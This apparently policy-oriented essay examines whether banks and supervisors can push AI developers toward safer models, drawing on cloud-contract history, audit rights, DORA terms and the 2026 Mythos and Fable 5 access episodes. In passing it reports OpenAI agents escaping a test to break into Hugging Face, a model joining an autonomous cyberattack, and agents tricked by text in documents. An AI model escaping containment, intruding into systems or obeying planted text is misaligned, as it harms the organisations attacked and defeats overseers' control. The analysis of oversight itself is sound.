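Early cloud contracts gave banks few rights. The U.S. Department of the Treasury found that early adopters struggled most to get audit rights and to stop a provider from ending the service without notice. One institution also wanted its contract to specify how the provider would handle encryption keys if the bank left, because a bank can't read its encrypted data without the keys.

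Supervisors changed these negotiations by limiting which contracts a bank could sign. Once the EBA required audit rights for the bank and its supervisor, a European bank could tell a provider that it had no choice but to insist on them. American banks complained to the Treasury that audit rights were harder for them to get. Their complaint was based on impressions rather than a comparison of signed contracts, and they may have hoped for similar support. It is still the closest thing to a test of the rules' effect, because American and European banks were dealing with the same few providers under different rules.

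Large institutions got better treatment on audits and information, though even the largest found the negotiations difficult. One small institution couldn't get the backup arrangement it wanted from a software provider because it was too small a customer to justify changing the normal service.

Cloud providers eventually found it easier to write one set of terms for financial firms than to negotiate with each of them. By 2023, cloud contracts increasingly let the bank, its chosen auditor or its regulator audit the provider. Microsoft now offers an addendum for financial firms that must comply with the EU's DORA. It explains how Microsoft works with its important subcontractors and gives customers extra rights to leave if they disagree with a material change involving one of them. Terms like these probably help small banks most, because small banks could not have negotiated them alone.

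Banks also began to share audits. If 100 banks each audited the same provider for two weeks a year, the provider would have about four teams of auditors in its buildings all year round. In pools of 20, the same banks would need only five audits, or ten weeks. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started one such group in 2017, and European banks and insurers have since used it to audit the largest providers. Providers reasonably doubt that inspecting data centres repeatedly adds much assurance, since a physical inspection would not have found the firewall that Capital One had misconfigured.

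Banks had less success when they asked cloud providers for more than documents and visits. Providers usually charged a fee for the time they spent on audits, and some gave only limited help when a bank wanted to test its recovery plans. One institution couldn't check whether a second region would take over its systems if a disaster sent many other customers there at the same time. Banks also didn't always use the rights they had. Large euro-area banks had left many critical contracts unaudited for years.

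### Why the pressure worked

A cloud provider can usually persuade an ordinary customer to drop an awkward clause, but it couldn't persuade a European bank whose supervisor insisted on it. Supervisors demanded the same thing of every bank, so no provider could wait for a less demanding bank, and three large providers were competing for the business. Complying was also easy, since it took only a clause, an outside auditor's report and some weeks of hosting visitors. Amazon did not have to redesign its servers or delay a new product. The Treasury found that some of the difficulties eased simply because providers came to understand why banks were asking.

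Banks were less successful where one of these conditions was missing. American banks, which had weaker rules to support their demands, struggled more over audits. Proving that a whole region could absorb a disaster would have been expensive, and the provider didn't do it. If AI developers respond in the same way, they will accept demands that are specific, compulsory for all banks and cheap to meet, and resist most others.

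### Conditions in contracts

AI developers already give business customers more contractual protections than cloud providers first did, probably because cloud contracts taught those customers what to expect. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the company to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract for its own convenience and bar it from training models on a customer's material. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lets a customer audit its data protection about once a year, at the customer's expense. OpenAI (2025) offers a similar yearly audit where data protection law requires it, but may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead if the law allows.

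These rights mostly concern security and personal data, but a bank that wants to know whether an agent will wrongly refuse refunds needs evidence about the model's behaviour. The table compares four things the bank could ask for with the developers' standard terms. The OpenAI entries on updates and audit reports come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement.

| What a bank could ask for | What the standard terms grant | What is missing |
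|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Notice of breaches of personal data, within 48 hours from Anthropic and "without undue delay" from OpenAI | Incidents in which a model misbehaves but leaks nothing |
| Test results | Outside auditors' reports on security | Error rates on work like the bank's |
| Notice of model changes | OpenAI gives notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | Notice of changes that alter the model's judgement |
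| Evidence of behaviour under attack | Anthropic gives a summary of its latest test of break-ins to systems that hold customer data | How often text in a document can manipulate the model |

An update that makes an agent stricter about refunds doesn't reduce what the service can do, so OpenAI would not have to mention it. Developers do voluntarily publish some of the missing information, such as reports on new models and retirement dates for old ones, and customers can often stay on a fixed version until it is retired. But developers can change these practices, and the tests they publish rarely resemble a card dispute.

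The notice periods are also short for a bank that depends on a model. A bank can switch drafting agents in thirty days, but not agents that settle disputes, which can take months to retest. Either developer may suspend its service sooner in an emergency. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses from the suspension.

One bank's findings can't easily help other banks. Anthropic's customers may use audit results only to satisfy their regulators or to check compliance with the addendum, and OpenAI treats the results as its own confidential information. OpenAI also forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures, so a bank might need permission to test its own agent by attacking it, depending on how it does the test.

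A developer's standard terms may not be the ones a bank signs, since large banks negotiate their own and many banks buy models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google under the cloud provider's contract. However, a vendor can satisfy the rules by writing terms for non-critical uses, which face fewer requirements. DeepL, which sells AI translation, wrote its *DORA Addendum* on the assumption that its services support non-critical functions, and the financial firm has to judge whether that is true of its own use.

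Evidence about attacks is worth asking for, and some already exists. Before Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, testers including the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were looking mainly for ways to misuse the model, for example in cyberattacks, whereas a bank would want to know how often a dishonest shop's delivery note can trick an agent. The success rate for a single attempt isn't enough, because a fraudster can keep trying. If a trick works 1% of the time, a fraudster who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 0.1% the chance is still about 10%.

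Banks could produce this evidence together, as they did with audits. If twenty banks shared the 400 hours of checking needed to show an error rate below 0.1%, each would spend 20 hours on every new model. Each bank would still have to test its own instructions and connections, because these can cause an agent to fail even when the model is good. But the shared test would be specific and inexpensive, and a supervisor could require a pass before any agent makes unattended decisions about customers' money, though none does yet. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, urged banks to ask vendors hard questions, because banks are responsible for systems they didn't design and can't inspect. The history of cloud audits suggests that vendors answer such questions more fully when a rule obliges the customer to ask.

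Banks also have data that developers want. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that a large American financial firm, a utility and a software company had each refused AI developers' requests for data. Developers need specialist knowledge to make models better at specialist work, so a bank could offer records of old disputes, with customers' details removed, in return for detailed test results. But "upper hand" is too strong. Developers are looking for other ways to get the expertise, and the companies refused because they feared training a future competitor, not because they wanted safer models.

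### Direct oversight

An authority that oversees a developer can ask for things no single bank would get. A developer would be foolish to send 500 banks a detailed account of how attackers beat its safeguards, because one of them would leak it, but it could give the account to one authority in confidence. An authority could also see patterns that banks can't. Suppose an update makes agents refuse an extra 1% of valid disputes. A bank that checks 300 valid disputes would find about three extra mistakes and might put them down to chance. An authority with the same figures from 30 banks would find about 90 extra mistakes.

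Developers' standard terms make little provision for this. Anthropic will accept more than one audit a year if a data protection regulator requires it, but this exception doesn't cover bank supervisors. Authorities in Britain and the EU could get stronger powers over a developer by designating it a critical third party. According to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Rohit Dhawan, who heads AI at Lloyds and advises the British government on it, proposed this in July 2026.

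Supervisors can also reach developers informally. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, on the threats its newest model might pose to banks. The briefing was voluntary, so Anthropic could decide how much to tell him.

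Legal powers would help less if supervisors couldn't examine the models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the same Anthropic model. The Federal Reserve then went at least three months without access to it, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Even with access, supervisors would need staff who could judge a model's behaviour, and AI developers pay such people far more than a central bank can.

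The existing powers are poorly suited to dealing with bad judgements by AI agents, but authorities could plausibly extend them to cover manipulation through text, because one successful trick could corrupt agents at many banks at once.

### Time gained by slow adoption

Regulated firms can also make AI safer by waiting to let agents act unattended. A bank that still has people approve refunds limits the harm its agents can do, whatever the developer does. The earlier forecast implies that agents will not make a quarter of large banks' routine decisions about customers' money on their own until about 2036.

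The years before then could produce useful evidence. Every time a handler overrules an agent, the bank records a disagreement. A bank that handles 2,000 disputes a day would collect half a million comparisons in a year of 250 working days. But banks have mostly kept such results private, and they have little reason to help their rivals by publishing them. Supervisors could collect the records and publish error rates without naming the banks.

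Delays by regulated customers hardly slow the developers, however. Suppose these customers provide 10% of a developer's revenue and postpone half of their purchases for a year. The developer loses 5% of that year's sales. If its revenue is doubling every year, it makes up the difference in about four weeks (log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074 years, or 27 days). Banks' caution therefore gives banks and supervisors more time to prepare, with almost no extra time for the rest of the world.

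### How much of developers' revenue is at stake

Developers don't publish revenue by industry, so any estimate has to start from the size of the industries. Finance and insurance, health care, government and utilities produce a little over a quarter of American economic output. Businesses and other organisations provided about 40% of OpenAI's revenue and 80% of Anthropic's around the start of 2026, based on what the companies indicated. If these regulated industries buy in proportion to their size, they account for about 11% of OpenAI's revenue and 22% of Anthropic's. Finance and insurance alone would account for about 3% and 6%.

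Those figures are probably too high, because software companies buy far more than their share. If regulated industries buy at half the rate their size implies, the range falls to between 6% and 11%. On the other hand, FF News reported that a manager at OpenAI said regulated industries were "leading the way" in moving AI beyond pilots. He was selling to those industries, but he had a real example in the London Stock Exchange Group, which was giving ChatGPT to 4,000 employees. A reasonable central estimate is about 10% of the two companies' combined revenue, and anywhere from 5% to 25% is plausible.

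Bank budgets provide a rough check on the figure for finance. KPMG's respondents expected to spend an average of $177 million a year on AI. If 50 large American banks each spent that much, and a tenth of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would receive about $0.9 billion a year. That is about 3% of their combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which was roughly $30 billion, and both have grown since.

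The share of revenue that comes from regulated customers determines which demands a developer would profit from meeting. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, including $2 billion from regulated customers. If a fifth of that $2 billion, or $400 million, depends on giving supervisors better evidence, and half of revenue is profit after the cost of running the models, complying would add $200 million a year in profit. That would easily justify a $20 million testing programme, but might not justify delaying the developer's main model by three months. If the delay cost a tenth of one quarter's sales, the developer would lose $500 million in revenue and $250 million in profit.

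These figures are invented, and they leave out growth. Cloud providers courted banks when banks were still minor customers because they wanted their later business. If agents do half of banks' work in the 2030s, as the forecast suggests they may, finance will be worth much more to developers than it is now. But less regulated buyers will shape the products first. Fintechs are ahead of traditional institutions in trying agents, and software companies can use them without anyone's permission. Start-ups also adopted the cloud before banks did. Banks still won audit rights, but they were negotiating over a finished product.

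### Where banks' demands miss the risk

Banks' requirements are mainly about continuity, confidentiality and the fair treatment of customers, but they overlap with safety. Narrow permissions, logs and a switch that stops an agent are useful whether the agent has misread a document, followed a fraudster's instructions or started pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A bank can object to an agent entering a system without permission even if it has no theory of misalignment.

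A model could pass a bank's tests and still be dangerous elsewhere. A bank has no reason to test whether the model would help someone build a weapon or sabotage research at the company that trained it. Developers also use new models internally before they sell them, and customers have no rights over that use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, so no bank's contract could have covered them. American agencies received models from OpenAI weeks after one of those models took part in an autonomous cyberattack, which suggests buyers don't punish developers severely for such incidents.

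Some demands from banks could even make models less safe. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could find and study attempts to get past the safeguards. The company acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. A bank generally wants a supplier to delete its data as soon as possible. If enough banks had refused the condition, Anthropic might have had to choose between losing them and monitoring the model less.

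Continuity can conflict with safety as well. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 model, citing national security. Anthropic concluded that it had to cut off every customer to comply. It disagreed with the order because it thought the weakness that prompted it was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. About two weeks later, the government allowed it to restore some access to Mythos 5 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access*, 2026). By 1 July, Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with more safeguards, including one that passed suspicious requests to an older model (Crosman, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, 2026).

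A bank whose agents ran on Fable 5 would have had to replace the model overnight, and Anthropic's terms allowed it to suspend the model immediately because of a legal order. Banks will reasonably want longer notice next time. But everyone would be safer if developers could withdraw a dangerous model within hours. The best way to meet both needs is probably for banks to keep a tested standby model, rather than sign contracts that require developers to keep a dangerous model running.

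The government also got additional safeguards in under three weeks, while the European rules on audit rights took years to affect most contracts. Governments can get developers to change faster than customers can, but their demands are not necessarily wiser.

Banks do have a reason to care how AI developers police other customers, because hackers can attack a bank with a model it has never bought. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese-developed agent to hack South Korean banks, Anand and colleagues reported. A bank's contract gives it no say in how a developer polices its other customers. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase has urged company leaders to join an American industry group on AI risks, and a group of large buyers could raise the matter more forcefully than a single buyer could.

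### The queue for Claude Mythos

Banks' bargaining power depends on being able to refuse a model, and in 2026 many of them were asking for access to one. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld general release and chose who could use the model through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

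JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named. Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that Bank of America had also been testing the Mythos model and that Morgan Stanley's chief executive had told analysts his bank had permission to use it. Access let a bank search its own systems for weaknesses before criminals had a similar tool, so banks without it were at greater risk of someone else finding theirs first.

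European banks waited much longer. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said British financial institutions would get the model within the next week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Later that month, people familiar with the plans expected European banks to get access within days or weeks, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). On 14 July the big British banks still had no date, Seers reported, and the few banks in Britain with access were mainly local operations of American banks. By then the US government was also restricting who could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access abroad.

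So a developer, and later the developer's own government, decided which banks could protect themselves with the best available tool. Banks that depend on such decisions don't start by demanding audit rights. Harriet Rees, Starling's chief information officer and another of the British government's advisers, concluded that Britain should build its own AI and form relationships with developers in countries such as France and China. Both steps would give banks other suppliers, but not soon.

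The episode is an extreme case. Mythos was scarce because Anthropic thought it was dangerous, and for a time banks had no close substitute. Most agents run on ordinary models that several developers sell, so a bank can credibly threaten to leave. Banks therefore have more power over older, well-understood models than over the newest ones, whose risks people know least about.

Banks also pressed Anthropic to release the model more widely and quickly, after it had restricted access on its own initiative for safety. They had good reason, since defenders need time to repair their systems. But customers who want the newest capability are unlikely to press developers to hold it back.

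### Whether safer practice spreads to everyone

The best argument that banks' demands help other people is that developers train one model for many customers. If banks insist that a model resist manipulation through text, the developer has to improve the model itself, and a shop or school using that model gets the improvement for free. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar pattern in regulation, which she calls the Brussels effect, where companies follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because that costs less than making two versions of a product.

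The cloud offers some evidence that regulated customers can make their suppliers safer. In November 2019, four months after Capital One announced its breach, Amazon released a version of its internal credentials service that was harder to exploit in the way the intruder had, and made it available to every customer. Publicity and questions from American senators probably mattered as much as anything in Capital One's contract. The safer version was also optional, and Amazon made it the default for new types of machine only years later. Ordinary security practices have spread with less publicity. Anthropic trains its staff in the American health privacy rules when they join and every year afterwards, which also benefits customers outside health care.

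Sceptics can point to at least as much paperwork. The SOC 2 reports that cloud providers give banks follow a standard that doesn't prescribe specific controls. A developer that gets the same questionnaire from hundreds of banks will hire a compliance team to answer it, and the researchers who could make the model safer may never see the questions. Test requirements can also go wrong, because if every bank asks for a score on the same test, developers will train their models to do well on it, and the score will gradually become a worse measure of how a model handles real disputes. A shared test would need new, secret cases for each release.

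Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different kinds of demand. Changes to a model tend to reach all its users, while changes to a contract usually apply only to the customer who demanded them. Microsoft's DORA addendum, for example, covers financial firms but not other customers that use the same servers. Nearly everything banks won from cloud providers was contractual, as is most of what they can now get from AI developers. If supervisors want wider benefits, they should ask for fewer documents and more evidence about how a model behaves, particularly under attack, since a developer can improve that evidence only by improving the model or its safeguards.

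As a rough estimate, there is a 75% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one leading developer's standard terms will promise financial customers advance notice of changes to the models behind their agents. That would be easy for the developer, and DORA already pushes banks to ask for something like it. There is about a 35% chance that by then a group of banks will run a shared test of a developer's models and a supervisor will accept the results. There is about a 3% chance that a leading developer will delay or withhold a model mainly because regulated customers objected.
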